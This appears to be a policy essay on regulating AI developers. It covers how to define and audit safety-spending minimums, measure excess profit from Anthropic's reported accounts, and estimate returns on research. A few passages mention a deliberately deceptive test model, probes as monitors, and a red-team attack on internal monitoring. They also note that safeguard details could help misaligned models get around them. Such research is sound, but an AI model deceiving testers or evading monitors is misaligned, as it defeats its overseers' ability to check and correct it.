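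Safety researchers would agree most that interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, counts as safety work. It might reveal that a model is deceiving its testers, which the model's answers alone may not. Some of it already has a practical use. Charnock and colleagues mention probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, as a way to monitor models in use. A hospital might pay for a model whose mistakes its developer can trace and correct, and engineers could use what they learn from interpretability to make the next model more capable.

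A law therefore can't classify safety spending only by whether customers would pay for the result. If it excluded everything they would pay for, a safety technique would stop counting as soon as it became popular. But developers could claim credit for a lot of work they were always going to do if the law counted everything that makes a model safer.

### One budget, two answers

The table divides a hypothetical research budget of $10 billion, close to what Anthropic spent in half a year. The narrow definition includes research on keeping models under control, interpretability, and tests for catastrophic abilities. The broad one includes anything that plausibly reduces harm.

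| Work | Cost | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on keeping models under control | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Interpretability | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Testing before release | $400 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Misuse filters | $300 million | Nothing | $300 million |
| Security against theft | $500 million | Nothing | $500 million |
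| Training to follow instructions | $1.4 billion | Nothing | $1.4 billion |
| Other research | $7 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Total counted as safety** | | **$500 million (5%)** | **$3 billion (30%)** |

Under a 10 percent minimum, this developer would have to spend another $500 million on safety by the narrow definition. By the broad definition, it would already exceed the minimum by $2 billion and be close to the one-third share that Bengio and his colleagues called for. Instruction training makes up nearly half of the broad total, and without it the broad share falls from 30 percent to 16 percent.

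A disclosure rule should require developers to publish each line of safety spending as well as the total, so that a reader who thinks security shouldn't count can subtract it. A legal minimum has to be measured against a single total, so the law must settle what counts. The narrow definition seems better for a minimum because it excludes most of what the developer would do anyway. A minimum would also give a developer good reason to argue over every borderline project, since each percentage point of this budget is $100 million.

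### Checking the figures

An accounting rule could require every developer to use the same named categories and treat mixed work the same way. This would stop a company from comparing its own broad figure with a rival's narrow one, but not from relabelling work. Suppose the developer in the table moves a $200 million instruction-training team into its "control research" department. Its narrow share rises from 5 percent to 7, although the team does the same work as before. American health insurers have a similar incentive to relabel spending, because the law requires them to spend a minimum share of premiums on care and related improvements. Requiring developers to recalculate earlier years whenever they change a category would partly solve the problem. Last year's share would then also rise to 7 percent, so the change would no longer look like an improvement. But the rule would not catch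 a team that keeps its old name while its work shifts towards the product.

Dollar figures are also hard to compare across companies, because some developers mainly rent their computing, as Epoch AI notes, while others own much of it. If a renter pays $3 for an hour on a chip and an owner records a cost of $1.50, an experiment that takes a million chip hours counts as $3 million of safety spending for the renter and $1.5 million for the owner. Reporting chip hours avoids this problem, though the hours need to be adjusted for chip speed.

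Time and compute records would also show when a safety team has plenty of staff but very little compute, which was Leike's complaint at OpenAI. But staff hours are becoming less informative, because timesheets don't cover work done by AI agents. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Measuring their work would require logs of the jobs they run.

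The share of compute used for safety also depends on the period measured. If a developer normally uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them on safety, its safety share is 6 percent. If total use falls to 50 units just after a large training run ends, the same safety work makes up 12 percent that week. A company allowed to choose its sample week could report that one, so a law should require figures for the whole quarter or let the auditor pick the weeks.

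Even inside the company, logs show how much compute a job used much more reliably than what the job was for. Vox described a project in which Anthropic's Evan Hubinger set out to build a model that lied to its users, to find out whether standard training would stop it from lying. Someone who saw only the training run could mistake this safety research for an effort to make the company's model deceptive. A company can more easily profit from counting capabilities work as safety work, since a team can describe a run that improves reasoning as work on making the model's judgment more reliable.

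Someone therefore has to read the experiments. An outside auditor could draw 400 research jobs at random, with larger jobs proportionally more likely to be chosen, so that each represents the same amount of compute. Suppose the developer labelled 40 of them as safety, in line with its published 10 percent. Two independent researchers, who haven't seen the labels, accept 28 of the 40 and find 4 more among the rest, for a total of 32, or 8 percent. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 5 to 11 percent, so the auditor couldn't conclude that the developer had missed a 10 percent minimum. If a sample of 4,000 jobs gave the same result, the range would narrow to about 7 to 9 percent and the auditor could conclude that, but the researchers would have to read ten times as many jobs. Whatever the sample size, the two researchers may still honestly disagree about what counts as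 safety work.

An ordinary financial auditor could confirm that the money left the company's account, but not judge whether it paid for safety work. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators might supply people who can. The company says that evaluators from several organisations will have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and will monitor metrics such as its compute allocation. Some evidence suggests that this kind of access is valuable. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. But finding a vulnerability is a clearer task than deciding whether an experiment was really about safety, and evaluators who are there by invitation may hesitate to accuse the company of overstating its safety spending.

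Publishing the results would let other researchers judge what the money bought. It is the best check against relabelled product work, because a company would have to present that work to experts as safety research. But readers can't tell from a paper how much the research cost, so a developer could report a $5 million experiment as a $50 million one unless it also supplied the compute record. Some good safety work is also unsuitable for publication. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of safeguards could help attackers, or misaligned models, get around those safeguards.

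Developers will object that several of these checks would expose trade secrets, and the objection has some merit. Charnock and colleagues concede that details of how a company divides its compute could alert competitors to a new training run well before release, and that news of a big shift towards internal research could push rivals to speed up their own. They suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators, or to outside reviewers under confidentiality agreements. A yearly percentage for each category would reveal little about any particular project, but an auditor needs to see chip hours by team and by week, which would reveal much more.

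## Deciding when a developer's profit is excessive

A duty to give back excess profit depends on a number that companies do not normally report. A company's accounts show its profit, which is its revenue minus its costs. Its excess profit is that profit minus the benchmark return on its capital. If investors need 10 percent a year, a company that makes $5 billion on $10 billion of capital has an excess profit of $4 billion, while a company that makes the same profit on $100 billion of capital is $5 billion short of a normal return.

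### From reported profit to excess profit

AI developers complicate this sum because they spend so much on research. Accountants usually deduct research in the year the company pays for it, even if the resulting model earns money for several years. A developer that doubles its research budget every year can therefore report a loss while its existing models make a great deal of money. One remedy is to capitalise the research, which means treating it as an asset that wears out over time, like a machine. The calculation is then:

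Excess profit = operating profit + research spending − the year's loss of value on research − (benchmark rate × capital)

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of investments. Accountants have already subtracted the year's research spending, so the calculation adds it back and instead subtracts the value that current and past research lost during the year. If research lasts five years, that loss is a fifth of this year's research spending plus a fifth of the spending in each of the previous four years. Capital is the money tied up in the business at the start of the year, including the remaining value of past research. The benchmark rate is the yearly return investors need.

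The result depends heavily on how long research is assumed to last, which is a guess. The loss-making developer from the earlier examples has revenue of $40 billion, spends $25 billion on research and loses $5 billion. Suppose its research spending in the previous four years, most recent first, was $12 billion, $6 billion, $3 billion and $1.5 billion. It also has $20 billion of other capital, and the benchmark rate is 10 percent.

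| Assumed life of research | Loss of value this year | Profit after that loss | Return investors need | Excess profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $25 billion | −$5 billion | $2 billion | −$7 billion |
| 2 years | $18.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.6 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| 3 years | $14.3 billion | $5.7 billion | $3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 5 years | $9.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $7 billion |

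The company falls $7 billion short of a normal return that year if its research is assumed to have a short life, and exceeds a normal return by $7 billion if the assumed life is long. The gap is this wide because the company is growing so fast. With a long assumed life, much of the year's loss of value comes from research done in earlier years, when the company spent far less. If it had spent $25 billion every year, the annual loss of value would be $25 billion whatever the assumed life. A longer life would then lower its excess profit, because investors would need a return on a larger stock of research that still had value. A growing developer therefore has a reason to argue for a short life and an established one for a long life, so a law should fix the assumed life before anyone knows whom it favours.

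Developers replace their models quickly, which is a reason to assume a short life for each one. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. Few customers will keep paying for the older model. But the methods, data and software behind an old model also go into its successors, which supports a longer life. Two years and three years both seem defensible, but in the table one gives a positive result and the other a negative one.

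The benchmark rate can also change whether a profit counts as excessive. Ten percent may be too low for a business that one bad forecast can bankrupt. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, speaking about the company's growth, said it goes bankrupt "if I'm just off by a year". At a rate of 25 percent, the developer in the table would be $1.8 billion short of a normal return with a three-year life, and $1.8 billion above it with a five-year life.

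Misjudging how long research stays useful does much less harm if the law lets a company carry its shortfalls forward with interest. A company that spends $100 million on research might deduct it all from this year's measured profit. If it instead spreads the cost over two years, it deducts $50 million now and $55 million next year, which is the remaining $50 million plus a 10 percent return. At a 10 percent discount rate, next year's $55 million is worth $50 million today, so the deductions are worth $100 million either way. The error matters most when a law assesses each year separately, collecting in good years and giving nothing back for bad ones.

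### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, so these ideas can now be applied to a real developer's accounts. The most quoted figure, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, is the least useful because $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion on a note convertible into a tenth of its shares. If the company's value rises from $10 billion to $50 billion, those shares are worth $5 billion. The company then owes something worth $4 billion more than before, so it records a $4 billion loss, although no cash has left its account. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic had raised billions this way from backers such as Amazon and Google before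 its valuation soared.

The same charge grew from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. A fall in Anthropic's valuation would have produced a gain instead. A company could therefore escape a tax on net income while its valuation was rising and owe the tax when its valuation fell, which is a good reason to start from operating profit.

The operating results are much smaller. They come from the filing and its November update, which Financial Express reported in *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures.

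| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | −$551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $974 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$567 million |

Anthropic's 2025 loss includes a legal settlement of $1.5 billion. Since then, its revenue has grown much faster than its costs. The company spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, down from 201 percent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express (2026).

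Anthropic lost money again in the third quarter mainly because it had to buy computing power under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

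### Five benchmarks

**A past average.** Several wartime taxes counted whatever a company earned above its peacetime average as excess. That works for a steelmaker with many ordinary years behind it, but Anthropic has had none. Its operating loss averaged $3.9 billion a year from 2023 to 2025. Applied literally, the benchmark would count any smaller loss as excess profit. Anthropic lost $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which is $1.6 billion less than its average loss over a period of that length. A legislature would presumably treat a negative average as zero. If the law then judged the second quarter alone, all $974 million of that quarter's profit would be excess.

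The formula's benchmark is a return on capital, so somebody has to decide what counts as capital. For Anthropic, the main question is whether to include cash. At the end of June it had assets of $147.4 billion, of which $131.7 billion was cash and short-term investments. Four quarters like the second would produce a profit of $3.9 billion, which is a return of 2.6 percent on all the assets but 25 percent on the $15.7 billion left after excluding cash and short-term investments.

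Leaving the cash out of capital is more consistent, because operating profit excludes the interest it earns. It also prevents a company from raising its profit threshold just by holding more cash. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November. If that money counted as capital, a 10 percent benchmark would let the company earn another $10.7 billion a year before any profit counted as excess, even if the money stayed in the bank. With the cash left out, the excess for the second quarter was about $580 million.

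That figure still treats research as a cost of the quarter. Capitalising it greatly changes the result for the first half of the year, when Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research. Tom's Hardware puts this at about five times the figure for the first half of 2025, so the calculation here assumes $2 billion for that period, along with $4.5 billion for the second half of 2025 and $2 billion for 2024. These are guesses, though the 2025 amounts fit well within the operating expenses of $12.65 billion for that year in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

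| Assumed life of research | Anthropic's excess profit, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deducted at once | −$1.5 billion |
| 1 year | $1 billion |
| 2 years | $3.7 billion |
| 3 years | $4.9 billion |

Anthropic reported an operating loss for those six months. On these assumptions, though, it earned well above a normal return if its research keeps its value for even a year. That is plausible, since serving customers cost only 15 percent of its revenue, but it depends on the 2026 research still being useful to customers in 2027.

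A law could instead use **profit margin**, treating profit above a set share of revenue, say 10 percent, as excess. Nobody would have to value research or decide what counts as capital. But a margin is a poor measure of how well investors did. A supermarket can earn a high return on its capital with a margin of 3 percent because it sells its stock so quickly, while a chip factory might need 30 percent to earn the same return.

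If profit above a 10 percent margin counts as excess, Anthropic had none in the second quarter, when its margin was 8.4 percent. The company prefers an adjusted margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the charitable charges. Nolan puts the adjusted margin at 19 percent for the second quarter and 15 percent for the third, which would mean an excess of about $1 billion in the second quarter and about $850 million in the third.

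A law should probably use the unadjusted margin. Paying staff in shares is a cost to the other shareholders, who end up owning less of the company. Whether to deduct donations is less clear, because a company could give money to charities of its own choosing to avoid handing that money to the public. Adding back the $2 billion in donations would turn the third-quarter loss into a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5 percent of revenue, which is still below the threshold.

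Resource rent taxes on oil and mining are based on a lifetime rate of return. A mining company spends heavily for years before it sells anything, so the tax authority keeps a running total of its losses and adds interest at the benchmark rate. The company owes none of this tax until its later profits have covered the total.

Carried forward with 10 percent annual interest, Anthropic's operating losses since 2023 had grown to about $14 billion by the end of September 2026. It would need almost five years to offset that total with profits at the second-quarter rate, or less than one year with annual revenue of $100 billion and a 20 percent margin. Existing resource rent taxes usually count cash instead of accounting profit, which would make Anthropic's total smaller. thezvi puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion, despite the operating loss. But it had still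 spent about $10 billion more than it had taken in over its life, so it would owe nothing on that basis either.

**A share of world output.** The Windfall Clause would apply once a developer's annual profit reached 0.1 percent of the world's yearly output, a threshold now above $100 billion. Anthropic would fall well short of that even if it had no costs, because four quarters like the third would bring in only $68 billion.

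This is how the five compare if Anthropic deducts research at once:

| Benchmark | Excess in the second quarter alone | Excess in the first nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past average, with losses treated as zero | $974 million | None |
| 10% return on capital, without cash | About $580 million | None |
| 10% of revenue | None | None |
| 10% a year since 2023 | None | None |
| 0.1% of world output | None | None |

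A company can have an excess in one quarter and none over the year, so a law should measure profit over at least a full year. For developers with long histories of losses, the lifetime return seems the fairest of the five measures, because it counts the bad years and is hard to manipulate by moving profit from one year to another. But it is slow to raise any money. A return on capital with a research life of two or three years would fund safety research sooner, though its supporters would have to defend the choice of research life against companies with billions of dollars at stake.

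### What investors expect

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company had sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It raised another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the first trades were at $111.50, which raised the larger valuation above $2 trillion.

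Investors would not pay a price that values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion if they expected its profits to stay near zero. If they want a 10 percent annual return at that valuation, Anthropic eventually has to earn about $150 billion a year. That is more than the Windfall Clause's first threshold, which seemed very remote when it was proposed.

Capital has to mean the money that investors put into the company, plus any profits it has kept, rather than its stock market value. The market price already includes the excess profits that buyers expect. If capital meant market value, the company's $150 billion a year in profits would contain no excess, because investors would "need" that same $150 billion.

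Under that definition, part of the tax could fall on investors who bought too late to receive the excess gains. Hindustan Times reports that Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion, and that at $83 a share each had a stake worth more than $100 billion. They could sell those stakes before Congress passed a tax. A pension fund that bought at $83 and hoped for an ordinary return would then bear part of a tax on gains that Google and Amazon had already taken. Announcing the tax early would reduce this problem, because buyers who expect a tax will offer less for the shares. The founders and most other existing holders cannot sell all their shares for between six months and a year after the sale at $83, so a law announced in that period would still reach much of the early gain.

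### Counting the losers

People mostly notice a company's profits after it has succeeded, and overlook the losses of those that failed. Suppose five developers each invest $10 billion. Four lose everything, and the fifth ends up with $60 billion. Its $50 billion profit on a $10 billion investment looks excessive, but the five together invested $50 billion and got back $60 billion, a gain of 20 percent.

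If the government takes half of the winner's $50 billion gain, the investors as a group are left with $35 billion, a loss of 30 percent. Anyone who expected that would not have invested in any of the five. The winner's return looks excessive only because the calculation leaves out the four failures.

Economists usually answer this with a loss offset, under which the government shares in losses as well as gains. It would collect $25 billion from the winner and pay $5 billion to each of the four losers. The investors would end up with $55 billion, a gain of 10 percent, and the government would keep $5 billion, half of the group's net profit.

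Investors do better still if the government pays its share at the start. It would cover $25 billion of the original $50 billion and later take half of the winner's $60 billion. The investors would invest $25 billion and receive $30 billion, so they would still earn 20 percent. The government, as an equal partner, would earn 20 percent too.

There are cheaper ways to offset losses. The four failed developers could sell their losses to the winner, which would deduct them from its gain and owe half of the remaining $10 billion. The investors would again have $55 billion. Letting a company carry its own losses forward, as a resource rent tax does, costs the government less but helps only companies that survive. Anthropic would benefit, but the four failed developers would get nothing.

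A legislature could also leave the losers out of the calculation and give the winner a much more generous benchmark. If the chance of success is one in five, a winner has to return five times its stake for investors as a group to break even. A charge of half of everything above that would come to $5 billion, the same as with a full offset. OpenAI's old cap on its first investors' returns, 100 times their stake, made a similar allowance for risk. But the odds are hard to know, and after a developer succeeds, its critics will tend to remember its success as inevitable. If the true chance were one in ten, a benchmark of five times the stake would be far too strict.

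Refunds for losses would be very hard to defend politically. Covering half of Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 would have cost the government about $4 billion. OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion that year, so covering half of that gap would have added more than $10 billion. Senators who had promised to make AI companies pay would have to justify giving these two more than $14 billion in public money.

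In AI, critics of refunds also have a stronger argument than the political one. If five developers race for a prize that only one can win, some of their spending merely takes business from each other, and the public may be better off if they race less. A refund would pay for half of the race. That is a reason to offset only part of a developer's losses, or to give no credit for certain kinds of dangerous research. But ignoring losses altogether would favour large companies with other businesses. Alphabet can deduct a failed AI project from its advertising profits, while a company that only makes AI models has no other profits to deduct it from.

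### Profit that ends up with another company

Comparing a developer's profit with even a perfect benchmark will not capture profit it has passed on to its suppliers. Developers sometimes pass on profit without intending to avoid a charge. When chips are scarce, their owners can raise prices, and part of what customers pay for an AI model becomes the chip owner's profit. That probably happened in Anthropic's third quarter, when expensive short-term computing was the main reason its operating profit turned into a loss. One of its suppliers is SpaceXAI, a rival developer, which Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the agreed capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

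Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reports, and its fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). They can therefore profit from Anthropic in at least three ways: by selling it computing power, keeping fees on its sales and owning its shares. A charge on Anthropic's own profit would affect only the value of their shares.

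A charge would give such companies a reason to move profit deliberately. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of excess profit, faces a 50 percent charge, and buys its computing from a cloud company that owns 20 percent of it. The two agree to raise the cloud bill by $4 billion. This reduces the developer's charge by $2 billion, so the higher bill leaves its owners only $2 billion worse off. The cloud company bears $400 million of that loss as a shareholder but receives $4 billion as a supplier. Together, the developer's owners and the cloud company gain $2 billion at the government's expense.

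The other shareholders lose $1.6 billion in this deal, so they will refuse it unless the cloud company compensates them, perhaps by paying a high price for new shares. Their resistance is the government's best protection when the developer is independent. The government lacks that protection with a company like Alphabet, which designs chips, runs a cloud business and develops frontier models itself. Alphabet could charge its AI division any price for computing, and the division has no outside owners who would object.

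Tax authorities usually judge prices between related companies by what unrelated companies would have paid. Computing power may have several such prices. An hour on the same chip can cost much more under a short contract than under a ten-year one, and many of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer could therefore defend a wide range of prices by choosing which contract to use as the comparison.

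The Windfall Clause would require consolidated accounts, which combine the profits of a parent company and its subsidiaries. These would stop Alphabet from hiding profit in its cloud business, but they would also mix its AI profits with what it earns from search advertising. They would not include the profits of an independent supplier that owns a fifth of the developer.

Renting chips can also lower measured profit. In some recent deals, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip designer Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October, according to Hindustan Times. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion of chips that last five years. If it borrows at 8 percent to buy them, its operating profit falls by $2 billion in the first year as the chips lose value, and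 the $800 million of interest is subtracted after operating profit is calculated. If it rents them at cost and records the payments as ordinary rent, its operating profit falls by the full $2.8 billion.

Renting the chips would therefore remove another $800 million from excess profit under a margin benchmark, but would make little difference under a return-on-capital benchmark. Under that second benchmark, a developer that buys the chips subtracts $2 billion for their loss of value and may subtract another $1 billion as a 10 percent return on the money tied up in them, for a total of $3 billion. A developer that rents them subtracts $2.8 billion in rent and gets no allowance for a return, because it has no money tied up in the chips.

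A government could extend the charge to chip makers and cloud companies, each with its own benchmark. That would capture more of the profit wherever it ended up, but would also cover companies that earn much of their money outside AI. A reinvestment minimum based on research spending avoids most of these problems. A developer that overpaid for research computing would increase its research budget, and therefore the amount it had to spend on safety.

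## Estimating what a piece of research earned

Even if a government could measure a developer's excess profit perfectly, it would not know how much of it came from research, because a popular brand, cheap computing or a shortage of competitors can also raise profits. That share matters to lawmakers who want to charge developers specifically for the gains from capability research. It also matters how much safety research earns, because a company needs no law to make it do work that pays for itself.

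The return on a piece of research is the profit the company made with it minus the profit it would have made without it. The second figure can only be estimated, so the return doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $5 billion from a model one year and $6 billion from its successor the next. The accounts show an increase of $1 billion, but if competitors' new models would have cut the old model's profit to $2 billion, the successor earned the company $4 billion.

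A company uses the same research in several products. One training method may improve a chatbot, a programming assistant and a search engine, and any division of the method's earnings among them is partly arbitrary. Competitors also learn from the research, so part of what it earns ends up in their profits.

### Comparing many companies

Economists usually avoid the problem of the missing year by comparing large numbers of companies. They collect figures for each company's output, labour, equipment and research stock, which is the remaining value of its past research. They then estimate how much more a company produces when it has more research but the same labour and equipment. The result is an elasticity. If it is 0.08, a company with 1 percent more research produces 0.08 percent more. The yearly return follows from it:

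Return on research = elasticity × output ÷ research stock

A company with $30 billion in output and a $10 billion research stock would have a return of 0.08 × 3, or 24 percent, so another $100 million of research would add about $24 million a year to its output.

Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, reviewed half a century of these estimates. The elasticities ranged from 0.01 to 0.25 and centred on about 0.08. For the company in the example, that range implies a return of 3 to 75 percent. They concluded that returns in developed economies were most likely between 20 and 30 percent. The consultancy Frontier Economics later analysed 1,150 estimates from 63 studies and arrived at a conservative average of 20 percent a year, according to the UK government, which commissioned the work.

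The method assumes that companies doing more research would have produced only as much as the others if they had done less. That can easily be wrong, because a company with a popular product sells more and can also afford more research. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, addressed this problem using changes in tax incentives for research. When a state makes research cheaper, companies with laboratories there do more of it for a reason unrelated to how well their products are selling.

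The other difficulty is knowing how quickly research loses its value, which a tax change can't fix. Hall (2005), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D: The Depreciation Problem*, tried two methods on the same American manufacturers. Comparing their output implied that research lost almost no value, while their stock market values implied a loss of 20 to 40 percent a year. Most researchers use 15 percent, which the economist Zvi Griliches settled on in his early work. The choice of rate hardly affects the elasticity, but it can change the return a great deal.

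The loss-making developer from the earlier examples shows by how much. It has revenue of $40 billion and has spent $47.5 billion on research over five years, $25 billion of it in the latest year. With an elasticity of 0.08, the results are:

| Value that research loses each year | Research stock | Return before that loss | Return after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $47.5 billion | 6.7% | 6.7% |
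| 15% | $42.2 billion | 7.6% | −7.4% |
| 20% | $40.6 billion | 7.9% | −12.1% |
| 40% | $35.2 billion | 9.1% | −30.9% |

An elasticity of 0.25 would turn the −7.4 percent in the second row into a gain of 8.7 percent. There is no good way to choose between the two elasticities. Almost all the estimates that Hall and colleagues reviewed come from manufacturing, and many studies found higher elasticities at companies that did a lot of research. This developer spends more than 60 percent of its revenue on research, and there are too few companies like it to estimate an elasticity for such companies alone.

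Even in ordinary industries, the average return on research is a poor guide to what one company earned. Hall and colleagues cite an estimate by Albert Link that large chemical firms earned 25 percent on their research, while large makers of transportation equipment earned 160 percent. They caution that measuring these returns is not a search for a "scientific constant".

### With and without the new model

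One way to estimate the return on a project is to compare forecasts of the company's profit with and without it. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues did this for 17 industrial innovations in a 1977 study that Hall and colleagues describe. They took the innovator's profit, subtracted what it would have earned on the replaced products, and adjusted for failed research. The median return to the innovator was about 25 percent a year.

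Suppose an AI developer spends $1 billion on research for a new model. The new model earns a gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) of $6 billion a year, and the old model would have earned $2 billion. The research therefore adds $4 billion a year, or $333 million a month, while the developer stays ahead, so it earns back its cost in three months. If competitors release an equally good model before then and price cuts remove the whole advantage, the research won't earn back its cost.

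Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones give some idea of how long a lead might last. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its release limits what a developer can charge for a closed model of the same ability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. An earlier study found an average gap of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

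These figures happen to cover the range in which the research goes from breaking even to doubling its money:

| Lead | Where the lead comes from | Added gross profit | Left after the $1 billion of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Average, 2023 to October 2025 | $1 billion | Nothing |
| 4 months | Average, early 2026 | $1.33 billion | $0.33 billion |
| 6 months | Stricter test, early 2026 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
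| 7 months | Upper estimate for cyber ability, October 2026 | $2.33 billion | $1.33 billion |

The last row uses a finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities. A model that is good at computer security might therefore earn extra profit for longer than a general one. Using another index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that an open-weight model in June matched a closed one released 3.4 months earlier. That lag would leave about $130 million.

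The true gap may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests indicate. A lead of nearly eight months would leave the developer with almost $1.7 billion.

But a developer's closest competitor is usually another closed developer. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. They scored 155.3 and 155.9 on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, a difference well within the margin of error. Two weeks later, Google released a model that scored 156.6. None of the three had much of a lead over the others. The developers could still earn extra profit if customers were slow to switch, or if each model was better at a different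 kind of work.

The forecast of the old model's earnings matters as much as the length of the lead. If the old model would have earned $3 billion a year instead of $2 billion, the research adds only $3 billion, and a four-month lead just covers the cost of the research. Only the developer has the sales data needed to make that forecast, and the answer it prefers will depend on whether the result determines a tax or a subsidy.

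The calculation should also include failed research. If the developer pays for one failed project of the same size for every success, each success has to earn back $2 billion, which takes a six-month lead. Hall and colleagues warn that case studies tend to choose "winners", so they may leave out part of this cost. But if the research also saves the developer $500 million on its next model, a six-week lead covers the original $1 billion.

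### Royalties, profit splits and share prices

Tax authorities need to value research when one part of a multinational company uses knowledge that another part developed. They can look for a royalty that unrelated companies have agreed on for similar knowledge. If the new model brings in $10 billion of revenue a year and comparable licences cost 20 percent of revenue, the research is worth $2 billion a year.

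This method works well for a drug patent when other companies have licensed similar drugs. Good comparisons are harder to find for a frontier model, because developers seldom license the inner workings of their best models to competitors. A company that can download an open-weight model only four months behind would also pay much less for a licence than one with no alternative. The royalty would therefore fall as open-weight models improved, even if the developer's customers kept paying the same prices.

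When there is no comparable licence, tax authorities can split the profit instead. They first set aside a normal return for routine work, such as running data centres and billing. They then divide the rest among the activities that made the product unusually profitable, often in proportion to their costs. Suppose routine work gets $1.5 billion of the model's $6 billion profit, which leaves $4.5 billion. If the developer spent $1 billion on the new research, $500 million on older research and $500 million on marketing, the new research gets half of the remaining profit, or $2.25 billion a year.

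Over a four-month lead, that comes to $750 million, so the research appears to have lost $250 million. Comparing forecasts showed a gain of $333 million from the same project. The profit split gives a lower figure because it assumes that every dollar of research and marketing contributed equally, while the forecast comparison credits the new research with everything the old model could not have earned. A law that used either method would have to specify which one, and a developer facing a charge on its research earnings would prefer the profit split.

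Another estimate comes from share prices. If a company's shares rise 3 percent on the day it announces a model, and similar companies' shares rise 1 percent, the announcement presumably raised investors' estimate of the company's value by 2 percent. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in Anthropic's share sale, that would be $30 billion. The calculation assumes that nothing else affected the shares that day, that investors judge models well, and that the announcement surprised them. If they had already thought the model 80 percent likely, the price would have risen by only a fifth of the model's value, and the correct estimate would be $150 billion.

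Share prices can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with research. Anthropic's first trades in November were 34 percent above the price at which it had just sold its shares, though its models had not improved in between. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, used data from 1985 to 2015 and found that research seemed to bring other companies larger benefits around the dot-com boom. The effect was strongest in the estimates that used market values, and they attributed it to investors' exuberance about research-heavy companies. AI shares in 2026 could easily have the same problem. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares to study, and Alphabet's price depends heavily on its advertising business.

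### Gains to the company and gains to society

A company can earn a good return on research that does little for anyone else, because some of its new profit comes from customers who leave a competitor. It can earn very little from research that helps many other companies. Bloom and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring how close companies were in technology and in the products they sold. If one company does more research, companies that patent similar technology tend to benefit, while those that sell similar products tend to lose business.

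They found that research returned 55 percent a year to society and 20.7 percent to the company that paid for it. Lucking and colleagues repeated the work with 1,985 companies instead of 705 and a further 15 years of data for most measures. Their estimates were 57.7 percent for society and 13.6 percent for the company. For another $100 of research, the yearly gains break down like this:

| Source of the gain | To the company | To society |
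|---|---|---|
| The company's own higher output | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Business taken from competitors | $10.10 | Nothing |
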